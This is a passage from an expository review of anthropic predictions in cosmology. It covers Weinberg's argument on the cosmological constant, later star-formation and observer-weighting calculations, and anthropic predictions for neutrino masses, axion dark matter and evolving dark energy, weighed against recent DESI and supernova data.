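To predict which of the permitted values observers should expect, we need the ensemble prior as well as the bound. Weinberg argued that we can know the prior's shape without knowing what produced the multiverse. The values of Λ that allow galaxies to form make up less than one part in 10^50 of the range that seems natural in particle physics, so a smooth prior is almost flat across them, as in the earlier worked example.

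The argument would fail if the prior had a spike or a dip at exactly zero. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, reply that nothing in known physics singles out zero, because Λ is zero only if unrelated contributions happen to cancel. They compare Λ with the temperature of Antarctic ice. The distribution of ice temperatures has to vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, because ice can't be colder than one or warmer than the other, but there's no reason to expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

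Garriga and Vilenkin describe models in which the prior isn't flat. In these, what we call Λ is the energy of a field that changes extremely slowly, and inflation makes every value of the field equally probable. The energy rises so gently with the field that even the narrow range of energies suitable for galaxies corresponds to a very wide range of field values, over which the slope can change a good deal. Where the slope is gentler, more field values have nearly the same energy, so the prior for Λ is higher there. Whether the prior is flat therefore depends on the field, and they also find several simple cases in which Weinberg's argument holds.

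Even with a flat prior, the upper bound alone does not make our value of Λ typical. Λ accounts for about 70% of the energy density of our universe, or about 2.3 times the density of matter. If all universes below a bound of 125 times the density of matter had equally many observers, the probability of a value this low would be 2.3/125, or just under 2%. It would be higher if observers became rare well below the bound. The prediction therefore depends on how quickly galaxies become scarce as Λ increases.

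### Estimating a typical value

In his 1996 talk, Weinberg argued that a typical Λ should be comparable to the density of matter when most galaxies were growing, not when the first ones formed. This lowers the expected value, but perhaps not enough. If most galaxies collapsed at a redshift of about 1, the average observer would measure a Λ more than 10 times the present density of matter. Astronomers at the time thought our Λ was at most about three times that density. Weinberg concluded that our value could be close to the expected one only if most galaxies had formed quite late.

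George Efstathiou had reached a more favourable result in 1995, in which bright galaxies became ten times rarer once Λ was 7 to 9 times the density of matter. Weinberg found that this calculation underestimated how easily matter collapses in universes with a large Λ. Correcting the error roughly doubled the value of Λ at which galaxies became rare, which made a small Λ less typical.

Martel and colleagues posted a fuller calculation in January 1997. Their proxy for the number of observers was the fraction of matter that ever collapses into objects large enough to form them. As is usual, they assumed that a given mass of galaxies produces the same number of observers whatever the value of Λ.

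They treated each dense region of the early universe as a ball surrounded by a shell of thinner material. If the density of the ball exceeds the average by a fraction δ, it collapses when

δ³ ≥ 1.46 × Λ/ρ_early,

where ρ_early is the average density of matter when the microwave background was released. A region with twice the excess density can therefore collapse despite a Λ eight times as large. The excess densities follow a bell curve, and Martel and colleagues inferred its width from the COBE satellite's measurements of the microwave background. For each value of Λ, they added up the matter in the regions that collapse, including some that falls in from the shells. With a flat prior, the resulting fraction is also the relative probability that an observer measures that value.

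The least certain step was deciding how massive an object must be to form observers. It must hold on to the elements its first stars make, since planets need them, but nobody knew how much mass that takes. Martel and colleagues tried objects ranging from a globular cluster, with perhaps a million stars, to a small group of galaxies. Density varies more from place to place on small scales, so if a globular cluster is enough, observers can exist at larger values of Λ, and our value looks less typical.

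The predicted distribution is broad, with its middle 90% extending from about 0.02 to 3.7 times the average value that observers measure. Astronomical data then allowed our universe a value of 0.01 to 0.04 times the average if observers need an object like the bright inner part of the Milky Way, and 0.03 to 0.15 times if they need a group of galaxies. So our value was probably low, but not extremely low. Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, reports the probability of a Λ no greater than the one later found as 5% or 12%, depending on technical assumptions. Garriga and Vilenkin give a similar 5 to 10%.

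### What physicists had predicted before 1998

In 1998, astronomers announced that distant supernovae were dimmer than they should be if the expansion of the universe were slowing down. These supernovae have a known intrinsic brightness, so how dim they look shows how far away they are. The observations implied that the expansion was accelerating, as it would if Λ were positive. Some recent data suggest that the dark energy may instead be changing over time.

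Bousso regards this as confirmation of Weinberg's prediction, part of which was certainly correct. With a flat prior, a Λ far smaller than galaxies require would be surprising, because many more universes with galaxies have larger values. By Martel and colleagues' calculation, the chance of a value less than a thousandth of the average is only about 0.4%. The argument therefore implied that Λ should be large enough for careful astronomers to detect, at a time when almost all physicists believed it was exactly zero.

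Martel and colleagues also wrote in advance that if Λ turned out to be more than two orders of magnitude below the average, they would have to conclude that the anthropic argument did not explain why it is small. The measured value is not that far below the average.

However, nobody had used the multiverse to predict that Λ would be 2.3 times the density of matter. The 1987 paper's upper bound, which it described as "quite large", was more than 50 times the true value. The 1997 distribution covered values that differed by a factor of nearly 200. Martel and colleagues also did not predict that Λ would be positive, since they did not calculate the probability of negative values.

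Martel and colleagues also had some idea of the answer. Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt had argued in 1995 that several kinds of astronomical data fitted best if Λ made up about 65% of the universe's energy density. Martel and colleagues compared their distribution with this suggested range, so their result partly explained existing hints. Those hints were far from conclusive. An early supernova study had favoured a share below 50%, but Martel and colleagues set it aside as too preliminary.

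So the discovery counted heavily against theories that made Λ exactly zero, but it did not favour the multiverse over every alternative. Smolin points out that Rafael Sorkin had correctly predicted the order of magnitude of Λ. Sorkin derived it without a multiverse, from causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity in which spacetime consists of discrete points.

### Later calculations based on star formation

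Matter that collapses into a galaxy does not necessarily form stars. The gas must first cool, and exploding stars can blow it out of the galaxy. More recent calculations therefore use the mass of stars as the proxy for observers. Simulations can follow the gas in detail, but running them far into the future for many values of Λ takes an enormous amount of computing.

*The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) calculates what fraction of ordinary matter eventually turns into stars for values of Λ from zero to 100,000 times its observed value. It uses an analytic model, a set of equations that give, for any date, the number of dark matter clumps of each mass and the rate at which stars form inside them.

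This fraction peaks at about 27%, when Λ is around a tenth of our value, and is 23% in our universe. It is also below the peak when Λ is close to zero, because clumps of dark matter then keep merging and becoming less dense, and thin gas cools slowly. When Λ is large, the clumps stop growing early and remain small, but they are dense, so their gas cools well and they still form stars efficiently. The fraction therefore declines slowly and falls below 5% only when Λ is more than 100 times our value.

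With a flat prior, this slow decline makes our value very atypical. A universe with a few hundred times our Λ turns only a few per cent of its matter into stars, but there are hundreds of such universes for every one with a Λ at or below ours. The median observer measures a Λ 539 times ours, and the probability of observing a value no greater than ours is 0.5%.

Simulations have given less extreme results. Those by Oh and colleagues, mentioned earlier, went up to 100 times our Λ and almost 100 billion years after the Big Bang. Barnes and colleagues published another set in 2018 that went up to 300 times our Λ but stopped after about 21 billion years. Sorini and colleagues compare the results, all of which assume a flat prior and count universes by the mass they contain:

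| Calculation | Observer proxy | Median Λ, relative to ours | Probability of a value no greater than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Matter in galaxies | 12.6 | 8.2% |
| Oh and colleagues | Simulated stars | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Simulated stars, with a delay for life to evolve | 59 | 1.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Stars in the analytic model | 539 | 0.5% |

The stellar calculations differ on how fast star formation declines as Λ increases. In the simulations by Oh and colleagues, 84% of observers measure a Λ below 34 times ours, whereas in the model by Sorini and colleagues, 84% measure a value above 73 times ours. The two distributions barely overlap, even though both groups assume that observers are proportional to stars.

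If the analytic model is right, the observed value of Λ is more than 500 times smaller than the average and now fails the test that Martel and colleagues set in 1997. It still passes according to the simulations by Oh and colleagues.

The model could make our value look less typical than it is, mainly because it does not explicitly include the energy released by matter falling into giant black holes, which can heat gas and stop it from forming stars. The model allows for some of this effect indirectly, because Sorini and colleagues set the strength of its supernova winds to match real galaxies, which contain such black holes. But universes with a large Λ make most of their stars in the far future. If black holes suppress late star formation more than the model implies, these universes have fewer observers than it predicts, and our value is more typical.

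Other corrections would make our value even less typical. For example, ordinary star formation may stop after about 10 trillion years. This would remove stars mainly from universes with a small Λ, because most stars in universes with a large Λ would have formed by then. The model also leaves out the gradual build-up of heavy elements, which helps gas cool, and does not cover negative values of Λ.

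### Possible explanations of the low probability

Sorini and colleagues see two main ways to interpret their result. Either the anthropic approach is invalid, or constants other than Λ also vary from one universe to another. They add that one of their basic assumptions might be wrong.

Letting more constants vary does not necessarily improve the prediction. Smolin cites a calculation in which the probability of a Λ as low as ours falls to about one in 10,000 when the size of the early density variations also differs between universes. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) points out that the prediction also depends on the measure.

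The flat prior may be the most important assumption. If Λ is proportional to the fourth power of some underlying energy, and all values of this energy are equally common, then the prior for Λ is proportional to Λ^(−3/4), which gives much more weight to small values. With this prior, the analytic model gives a 39% probability of a value no greater than ours, and a median of only 2.8 times ours. By a rough calculation from these figures, the measured value favours this prior over the flat one by a factor of about 20.

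Sorini and colleagues do not think this rescues the prediction, because they know of no compelling reason to adopt that prior. The prior does arise in Garriga and Vilenkin's models where Λ is the energy of a field and grows as the fourth power of the field's value. But these models assume that some unspecified mechanism has set the rest of the vacuum energy to zero, which is most of what the multiverse was supposed to explain. They also need a parameter smaller than about 10^−119.

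The new result also weakens the multiverse explanation of why Λ and the density of matter are so similar today. Matter was far denser than Λ in the past and will be far less dense in the future. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that typical observers live soon after galaxies form, and that in most universes with galaxies, the galaxies form at about the time Λ overtakes the density of matter. According to Sorini and colleagues, a universe with 100 times our Λ takes about 20 billion years to make half its stars. By then, Λ is about 10^14 times the density of matter. If most observers live in universes like that, the similarity we see is unusual.

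### Whether the argument needs other universes

Smolin objects that Weinberg's upper bound does not depend on a multiverse. We can see that our universe is full of galaxies, which could not have formed if Λ were far above the bound, so Λ cannot be that large. The argument doesn't require any premise about life either, and Smolin remarks that a robot could make it.

Smolin makes the same point about a prediction by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who worked out that carbon nuclei must have a particular energy state because stars could not otherwise make enough carbon. Hoyle needed only the fact that carbon is plentiful, although people often describe his prediction as a deduction from the existence of life. His reasoning would still have worked if living things had contained no carbon.

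Smolin determines which premises a prediction tests by asking what physicists would give up if it failed. If they had measured a Λ far above Weinberg's bound, they would have looked for another way galaxies could have formed, such as larger density variations in the early universe. They would have had no reason to conclude that there is only one universe.

Smolin is right about this. The bound was not a risky prediction either, since Bousso acknowledges that other astronomical data already limited Λ more tightly. Physicists use a population of observers in different universes only when they calculate what a typical observer would measure. A multiverse theory can fail at this step, but Smolin thinks the step is unreliable because the answer changes with the choice of universes and observers. *Anthropic predictions* replies that such predictions are statistical, but physicists can still use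 them to confirm or falsify a model at a stated level of confidence. The flat-prior model would fail at the 95% level on the figures from Sorini and colleagues, but survive on those from Oh and colleagues.

Bousso also answers that Weinberg's purpose was to explain why Λ is small, not to improve the limits on it. Smolin's deduction takes galaxies as given, so it cannot explain why they exist. If there is only one universe, and its Λ was equally likely to have any value in the natural range, the chance that it would contain galaxies is less than one in 10^50. In a multiverse that includes every value of Λ, some universes almost certainly contain them. If we may treat the existence of observers as evidence, it therefore enormously favors the multiverse over a single universe with a random Λ. It does not similarly favor the multiverse over a law that requires Λ to be small, although nobody has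 yet found a convincing one.

The typical value, by contrast, may not help to decide whether there is one universe or many. Sorini and colleagues note that the calculation is the same whether the other universes exist or merely could have existed. A good match with the observed value would support the assumed distribution of possible values, but it would not show how many of them are real. Martel and colleagues accepted in 1997 that astronomical observation alone could not confirm that other universes exist. They expected that advances in fundamental physics would be needed to settle whether Λ varies.

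## Predictions for neutrino masses, dark matter and changing dark energy

If the weighting method works for the cosmological constant, it should work for other quantities too. Predictions are most informative when made before the measurement, because physicists cannot adjust their assumptions to fit an unknown result.

### The sum of the neutrino masses

Nobody has yet measured the neutrino masses. Neutrinos can change type, which explained the missing solar neutrinos, only because they have mass. Measuring these changes gives the differences between the squares of the three masses, but not the masses themselves. The differences imply that the masses add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts (eV), about one nine-millionth of the mass of an electron. Laboratory upper limits are much looser. *Relaxing DESI DR2 BAO Constraints on ∑mν with Planck and SPT-3G 2018* (2026) puts the limit on the electron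 neutrino from the KATRIN experiment in Germany at 0.45 eV, while *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* quotes 0.31 eV. Either limit would allow a sum of around 1 eV.

There are more than a billion neutrinos for every atom, so even a tiny neutrino mass affects how galaxies form. Neutrinos add to the density of matter but move too fast to settle into galaxy-sized clumps, and this slows the growth of dark matter clumps. Heavier neutrinos slow it more.

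In the early 2000s, Max Tegmark, Alexander Vilenkin and Levon Pogosian argued that observer selection could explain why neutrinos are so light. They used a flat prior for the sum of the neutrino masses and weighted universes by the share of matter that collapses into galaxy-sized clumps. Their approximate formula implies that such clumps almost disappear when the sum reaches about 10 eV.

Bousso, Mainemer Katz and Zukowski (2015), in *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure*, recalculated the number of clumps numerically and found that the formula fails for heavy neutrinos. Clumps become rarer as the sum of the neutrino masses rises to about 10 eV, and more common again beyond that. Neutrinos this heavy suppress small clumps so strongly that the first objects to form are as large as clusters of galaxies, and galaxy-sized clumps form inside them at about the same time. If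 the number of observers were proportional to the mass in these clumps, a typical observer would measure a sum far above what our data allow.

The prediction therefore needs another reason why observers are rare above 10 eV. Bousso and colleagues argue that with neutrinos this heavy, gas would stay too hot to make many stars. In our universe, gas cools efficiently in clumps about as massive as the Milky Way's, but in cluster-sized clumps cooling takes longer than the age of the universe. Our clusters contain galaxies because they collected ones that had already formed in smaller clumps. With heavy neutrinos, few galaxies would have formed early enough for clusters to collect.

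They therefore set the observer weight to zero above 7.7 eV if one neutrino carries almost all the mass, and above 10.8 eV if the three masses are equal. They also regard the failure of cooling as a prediction, which simulations of galaxy formation could test. If stars still formed easily at 30 eV, small neutrino masses would be too improbable for the explanation to work.

With the cutoff, the distribution peaks at about 1 eV. The minimum sum of 0.058 eV is just within two standard deviations of the median, which corresponds to a typicality score of a little over 0.02.

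How well the prediction fits depends on the prior. Bousso and colleagues assume that the number of universes per factor of ten in summed neutrino mass grows as that mass to the power n, where n = 1 is the flat prior. If one neutrino carries almost all the mass, the minimum sum stays within two standard deviations only for n between 0.09 and 1.0, which puts the flat prior at the upper edge. If the three masses vary independently, their exponents add, so three flat priors would give n = 3, well outside the range.

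The prediction fits the data better if the three masses are nearly equal, perhaps because some symmetry links them. A single prior then covers all three, and their sum must be at least 0.15 eV, which is closer to the predicted peak. Bousso and colleagues therefore found a mild preference for nearly equal masses. In 2015, cosmological data allowed any sum up to about 0.23 eV, so whether the masses were nearly equal was still an open question.

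### What the newest neutrino limits allow

The limits are now much tighter, but they depend on assumptions about dark energy. *Exploring the Limits* (2026) cites an upper limit of 0.064 eV from DESI, the Planck satellite and the Atacama Cosmology Telescope if Λ is constant, and 0.055 eV when South Pole Telescope data are added. If dark energy can change over time, the limit from DESI and the microwave background rises to 0.163 eV. *Constraints on the Sum of Neutrino Masses from ACT DR6 and DESI* (2026) finds a similar increase, from 0.052 to 0.111 eV. *Neutrino mass constraints in interacting dark energy models after DESI DR2* (2026) considers models in which dark energy and dark matter exchange energy, and finds limits from 0.051 to 0.129 eV, depending on the form of the exchange. All these limits are at 95% confidence.

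Limits on neutrino masses depend on what is assumed about dark energy. DESI's distances imply slightly less matter than the microwave background does, and massive neutrinos make the mismatch worse because they add to the matter. With a constant Λ, the data therefore allow only small neutrino masses. If dark energy can change over time, the same distances are compatible with more matter.

Some of the constant-Λ limits are below the minimum of 0.058 eV set by laboratory experiments, so something in those analyses is probably wrong. *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (Efstathiou, 2026) discusses another possible cause, the optical depth, which is roughly the fraction of the microwave background that scattered off electrons after the first stars ionised the gas between galaxies. Planck's polarisation data give about 0.057, but a value near 0.09 would remove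 most of the conflict. The limits are far weaker without microwave background data. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues, 2026) obtains a limit of 0.59 eV from an analysis that relies mainly on DESI.

The data therefore count against the preference for nearly equal masses. Of the combined limits above, only 0.163 eV allows a sum of 0.15 eV. The broader prediction survives only because Bousso and colleagues had already tested it against the lowest possible sum. New data have ruled out the larger sums that would have fitted it better.

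A neutrino mass sum of about 0.06 eV could favour a rival theory in which the lightest neutrino has no mass, since such a theory would allow only a few values for the sum, including this one.

### Dark matter made of axions

The axion is a hypothetical light particle proposed to explain why the strong nuclear force affects matter and antimatter so similarly. It is also a dark matter candidate, and the amount of axion dark matter could vary from place to place even if the laws of physics did not.

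During inflation, the axion field takes some starting value in each region, which physicists express as an angle θ between −π and π. Later the field begins to oscillate, and the energy of the oscillations behaves like dark matter. For small angles, its density is proportional to

√m × f² × θ²,

where m is the axion's mass and f is a constant that sets the range of the field and how weakly the axion interacts. For many values of m and f, a typical angle would produce far more dark matter than we see. Regions with a small angle are rarer, but they may contain more observers.

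Baryakhtar, Cyncynates and Henry (2026), in *Axiverse Lampposts*, calculate how probable our amount of dark matter is on this view. The ratio of dark matter to ordinary matter, ζ, varies across the ensemble and is about 5 in our universe. If inflation happened at high energy, every starting angle is equally probable, which lets physicists calculate the ensemble prior for ζ unusually directly.

The observer weight is less secure. Baryakhtar and colleagues set it to zero for ζ below 2.5, where galaxies would form too slowly, and above 100, where there would be too little ordinary matter for gas to cool and form stars. Between these limits they use a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), which is proportional to the amount of ordinary matter in a causal patch, the region one observer could ever be in contact with. The total matter in the patch when Λ begins to dominate does not depend on ζ, and ordinary matter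 is a fraction 1/(1 + ζ) of it.

With a single axion, about 30% of observers find no more dark matter than we do, so our value is quite typical. But string theory suggests there may be tens or hundreds of axions. If each of them could produce too much dark matter on its own, all their angles must be small, and the prior becomes proportional to ζ^((N−2)/2) for N axions. The table gives the probability of a ratio no greater than ours. The second column comes from Baryakhtar and colleagues. The third comes from repeating their integral with equal weight for every value of ζ between the limits, as if one counted observers per unit of ordinary matter.

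| Number of axions | Weight of 1/(1 + ζ) | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 2 | 16% | 3% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.2% |

Baryakhtar and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of weight is uniquely correct, but point out that the general trend hardly depends on it. The probability falls steeply in both columns of the table, which supports this. The individual probabilities do depend on the weight, by a factor of about 4 for one axion and 11 for four. They also depend on the limits; for example, with the original weight, lowering the upper limit from 100 to 20 raises the probability for four axions from 2% to 12%.

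If inflation was long and happened at low energy, the heavier axion fields would have settled close to zero before it ended and would produce little dark matter. Only the axions that could still produce a substantial amount reduce the probability, so a theory with a hundred axions may behave like one with two or three.

Astronomers knew the ratio of dark to ordinary matter long before anyone made these calculations, so agreement with it is a consistency check. Nobody has detected an axion, so whether axions exist is still an open question. Baryakhtar and colleagues expect several kinds of axion, with comparable densities, to make up the dark matter. They think the easiest to find are the axion tied to the strong force and heavy axions that contribute a small part of the total.

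Detecting an axion could make the observer-selection explanation testable. Physicists could calculate the axion's starting angle from its measured mass, decay constant f and density. An angle near 1 radian would need no special explanation. A very small angle would be expected under observer selection but would otherwise be a coincidence.

### Whether dark energy is changing

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. To look for change, they usually fit

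w = w₀ + w_a × (1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A constant Λ has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

DESI's first results in 2024 favoured changing dark energy when cosmologists combined them with supernovae and the microwave background. According to Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?*, the preference in the second set of results was 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 standard deviations (σ), depending on which of three supernova catalogues was included. If dark energy is constant, chance produces a departure of at least 3σ about once in 370 trials. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations*, thought it "implausible" that future surveys would restore support for constant dark energy.

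The strongest result soon weakened. It came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, and when astronomers recalibrated them in a catalogue called DES-Dovekie, 4.2σ fell to 3.2σ. The analyses from 2026 differ mainly in which data they combine:

| Analysis | DESI and microwave background | DESI and supernovae | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forero-Sánchez and colleagues | 2.8σ | 1.6σ | 3.1σ |
| DESI's newest hydrogen data | 2.7σ | not given | 3.2σ |
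| Efstathiou | not given | 0.25σ to 2.0σ | not given |

The middle row comes from *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), which added measurements of distant hydrogen gas. The three analyses largely agree where they overlap. DESI and supernova data alone give only a weak preference for changing dark energy, and adding microwave background data raises it to about 3σ.

Efstathiou concludes that there is "no compelling case" for changing dark energy. A small reduction in the matter density would bring the microwave background into line with the other data for most of the distances DESI measures, without any change in dark energy. The reduction is only about 2σ, and errors in the optical depth could account for it.

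The nearest supernovae are a separate problem because other telescopes observed most of those in the Dovekie catalogue, so astronomers have to match the brightness scales to about 1%. When Efstathiou removes the nearest supernovae, the preference for changing dark energy drops from 2.0σ to 0.25σ. Capozziello and colleagues likewise found that the earlier signal disappeared without these supernovae.

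*Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports a new supernova catalogue as further evidence for changing dark energy. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that a 3–4σ preference for changing dark energy remains even if the surveys have misjudged the size of their errors or how the errors are related. This does not rule out a mistake in the brightness scale of one group of supernovae. The evidence is worth taking seriously, but it is too sensitive to small calibration errors to count as a discovery. DESI plans to release its second data set publicly in spring 2027.

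### Huang's model of changing dark energy

If dark energy is changing, it must involve something other than the constant in Weinberg's argument. Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, proposes a multiverse in which Λ is negative, as it is in most known stable states of string theory. An extremely light axion field adds enough positive energy to make the total positive today. As the field moves towards its minimum, its energy falls, the total becomes negative, and the universe eventually collapses.

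Huang varies the axion's mass, the negative Λ and the field's starting value between universes, and keeps everything else as it is in ours. The priors on Λ and the starting value are flat, and the prior on the mass gives every factor of ten equal probability.

The observer weight is the length of time during which observations are possible. This period begins when matter starts to collapse into clumps large enough for galaxies like ours, and ends when the combined potential energy of the field and Λ falls below zero. Huang counts observations made at the same cosmic time only once, so a universe with twice as many galaxies gets no extra weight. In a universe with a positive Λ, the period could last for trillions of years, and its length would depend heavily on the assumptions. In this model, the universe's collapse usually limits it to a few tens of billions of years.

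Huang then picks a random moment in each window and calculates the share of the energy density that is matter. The probability that this share is between 0.1 and 0.9 is 43%, or 39% with a flat prior for the mass itself. Closing the window at other points, such as when expansion stops, gives probabilities between 31% and 48%. The share in our universe today is about 0.31, so under this model it is unsurprising that matter and dark energy now have such similar densities.

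Astronomers have known the share since around 2000, so this result is not a successful prediction. Huang considers an anthropic argument unhelpful if it conflicts with the similarity between matter and dark energy, and cites the calculation by Sorini and colleagues as an example. If physicists discard the weights that give the wrong answer, agreement among the rest is weak evidence. The model also assumes that dark energy was positive early on, and Huang acknowledges that it does not explain why Λ is not enormous.

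The prediction for how w changes is more informative. Huang selects universes in which expansion is accelerating and matter makes up the same share of the energy as in ours. At first the field barely moves, so w stays close to −1, but w then rises faster and faster. The negative Λ cancels much of the field's energy, so as the total approaches zero, a given loss of energy becomes a larger fraction of what remains. Very slow change is improbable because the field would have to start in a narrow range of values, and very fast change leaves little time for observers.

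To test this, Huang fitted a broad family of similar field models to DESI, Planck and DES-Dovekie data and found a 2.7σ departure from a constant Λ. The fit also mildly favours the accelerating rise over a slow one. But Huang writes that DESI's hint of a recent rapid rise in w partly motivated the formula used in the fit, so the data are not a fully independent test. The result also relies on some of the supernova and microwave data whose calibration is in dispute.

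The standard formula with w₀ and w_a fits better than Huang's family. It scores −8.2 relative to a constant Λ, compared with −3 for Huang's family, on a scale that penalises adjustable parameters and where lower is better. Its best fit has w below −1 in the past, which an ordinary axion field cannot produce. If future surveys confirm that w was once below −1, the axion model is wrong. Finding that w stays at −1, with much smaller errors, would also be strong evidence against it.

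Confirming the accelerating rise would support the combination of an axion and a negative Λ, but it would be much weaker evidence about other universes, because a single universe with the same field and starting value would expand in exactly the same way. The multiverse hypothesis adds only the claim that such starting values are typical.

### Hits, misses and undecided cases

Both hits in the table concern quantities that astronomers had already measured.

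| Quantity | Prediction | Known beforehand? | Latest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of neutrino masses | Most likely about 1 eV, with 0.058 eV just within 2σ | Only that it was between 0.058 and 0.23 eV | Combined limits from 0.051 to 0.163 eV | Undecided |
| Pattern of neutrino masses | Nearly equal masses mildly favoured, with a sum of at least 0.15 eV | No | Most combined limits are below 0.15 eV | Probable miss |
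| Ratio of dark to ordinary matter | 30% chance of a value no greater than ours, with one axion | Yes | About 5 | Hit |
| Make-up of dark matter | Several axions with comparable densities | No | No axion detected | Undecided |
| Matter's share of the energy density | About 40% chance of 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | About 0.31 | Hit |
| Change in dark energy | w rises from −1 at an accelerating rate | Partly, from DESI's earlier hints | About 3σ for some change, in dispute | Undecided |

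## How unknown requirements for life weaken a prediction

Every prediction so far has used a stand-in for the number of observers, because nobody can calculate that number. Physicists can estimate how much matter collapses into galaxies and how many stars form. To estimate the number of observers, they would also need to know how often planets form, how often life begins on them, how often it becomes intelligent and how long it then lasts. Earth is the only planet known to have life, and we cannot infer from it how often life begins because of observer selection.

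Even a complete theory of biology would not settle how to count observers. Trotta and Starkman, in *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, ask whether later generations are new observers if they inherit earlier measurements, and whether a whole civilisation counts as one observer. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) adds that the value of Λ most favourable to life may differ from the value most favourable to intelligent observers.

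### Proxies for the number of observers

Physicists have tried four main kinds of observer proxy for Λ:

| Observer proxy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Matter in galaxies above a minimum mass | Observers need a galaxy at least that large, and arise in proportion to its mass |
| Mass of stars formed | Each unit of stellar mass produces equally many observers |
| Entropy produced | Observations are proportional to the entropy that matter produces |
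| Possible observations | Civilisations use the energy within reach as sparingly as physics allows |

Each proxy leaves further choices open. For the neutrino prediction, Bousso and colleagues tried two versions of the galaxy proxy. In one, observations continue for as long as a galaxy lasts, and in the other they happen only while it is growing.

The prediction also depends strongly on the minimum galaxy mass that observers need. Bousso, Harnik and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, compared three minimums. If observers can arise in dwarf galaxies of 10 million solar masses, our Λ is 3.5σ below the predicted median. The gap falls to 2.9σ for a minimum of a billion solar masses, which a galaxy may need to keep its heavy elements, and to 1.8σ for a trillion, roughly the mass of the Milky Way. However, they saw no compelling reason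 to think that observers need a galaxy as large as the Milky Way. Cline, Frey and Holder (2007), in *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe*, likewise thought such conditions made anthropic predictions look increasingly arbitrary.

### Weighting universes by possible observations

In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, Starkman and Trotta (2006) show that a different proxy can reverse the usual prediction. They keep the standard assumptions that only Λ varies, its values are positive and the ensemble prior is flat, but they weight each universe by the greatest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make.

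This number is the number of civilisations multiplied by the number of observations each can make. Starkman and Trotta assume that civilisations are too rare to compete for the same matter, and argue that the prediction then does not depend on how many there are. The number of observations each can make has a physical limit, because every observation uses energy and the minimum needed is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A civilisation can therefore make the most observations by gathering all the energy it can and waiting until the universe is as cold as it will ever be.

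A smaller Λ raises the limit in two ways. Expansion starts to accelerate later, so the civilisation can reach more matter before it recedes out of range, and the energy it can collect grows as 1/√Λ. The final temperature is also lower. An accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero, because its horizon gives off faint radiation at a temperature proportional to √Λ. For values of Λ well below ours, the maximum number of observations is therefore

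N ∝ (1/√Λ) / √Λ = 1/Λ.

With a flat prior, a range of Λ ten times lower contains a tenth as many universes, but each universe allows ten times as many observations. Each tenfold range therefore has the same total weight, and there are infinitely many such ranges between our Λ and zero. The total is finite only if Λ has a smallest possible value. Starkman and Trotta estimate that this value is about 10^377 times smaller than ours, based on the roughly 10^500 vacua that string theory may have. With that minimum, nearly all the probability lies far below our value.

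| When observers arise, relative to the present cosmic age | Probability of a Λ at least as large as ours |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 5 in 10,000 |
| The same | 9 in a million |
| Ten times | 4 in a trillion |

The probability is lower if observers arise later because, in universes with a large Λ, most matter has moved out of reach by then. The smallest Λ is speculative, but the result does not depend entirely on it. If the smallest value is only ten billion times below ours and observers arise at the present cosmic age, the integral gives a probability of about 0.06%.

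Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weight is "certainly no worse" than counting galaxies. Neither particle physics nor probability theory determines which weight to use, and the choice changes the answer enormously. They conclude that anthropic reasoning cannot explain the value of Λ, and probably cannot explain the value of any other constant.

Trotta and Starkman count looking up the value of Λ, or telling it to someone else, as an observation, so their argument doesn't require civilisations to keep measuring Λ forever. They need only assume that civilisations spend the same share of their energy on observing Λ whatever its value.

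The claim that the weight is no worse than the usual one is harder to defend. Under this weight, nearly all observations happen after the universe has reached its lowest temperature, which for ours is about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. The microwave background is now at 2.7 degrees and will take more than a trillion years to get that cold. Our observations would therefore be extremely atypical whatever the value of Λ. Counting stars does not have this problem. According to Sorini and colleagues, about a quarter of all the stars that will ever form in our universe are older than the Sun, so we live at an ordinary time.

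We can therefore reject some weights using what we already know, and Starkman and Trotta's choice is poor. But they are right that we can't use the weighting formula to predict anything until someone justifies the weight.

### Weighting universes by entropy

The causal entropic principle of Bousso and colleagues tries to avoid detailed assumptions about life. Entropy measures how far energy has degraded into forms that can no longer do work. Any observer must use energy to make an observation, and this produces entropy. The principle makes two assumptions:

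- Only one causal diamond counts. This is the region that a single observer's history could both influence and receive signals from.
- The number of observations is proportional to the entropy that matter produces inside the diamond.

Bousso and colleagues found that most of this entropy comes from dust heated by stars. Dust absorbs about half of all starlight and re-emits it as infrared light. This produces a lot of entropy because it spreads the energy of each visible photon over more than 100 infrared photons. Exploding stars, cooling galaxies and matter falling into black holes all produce less. A universe like ours but without heavy elements would have no dust, and its weight would be about 100 times smaller. The weight therefore reflects some conditions for life without anyone having to specify them.

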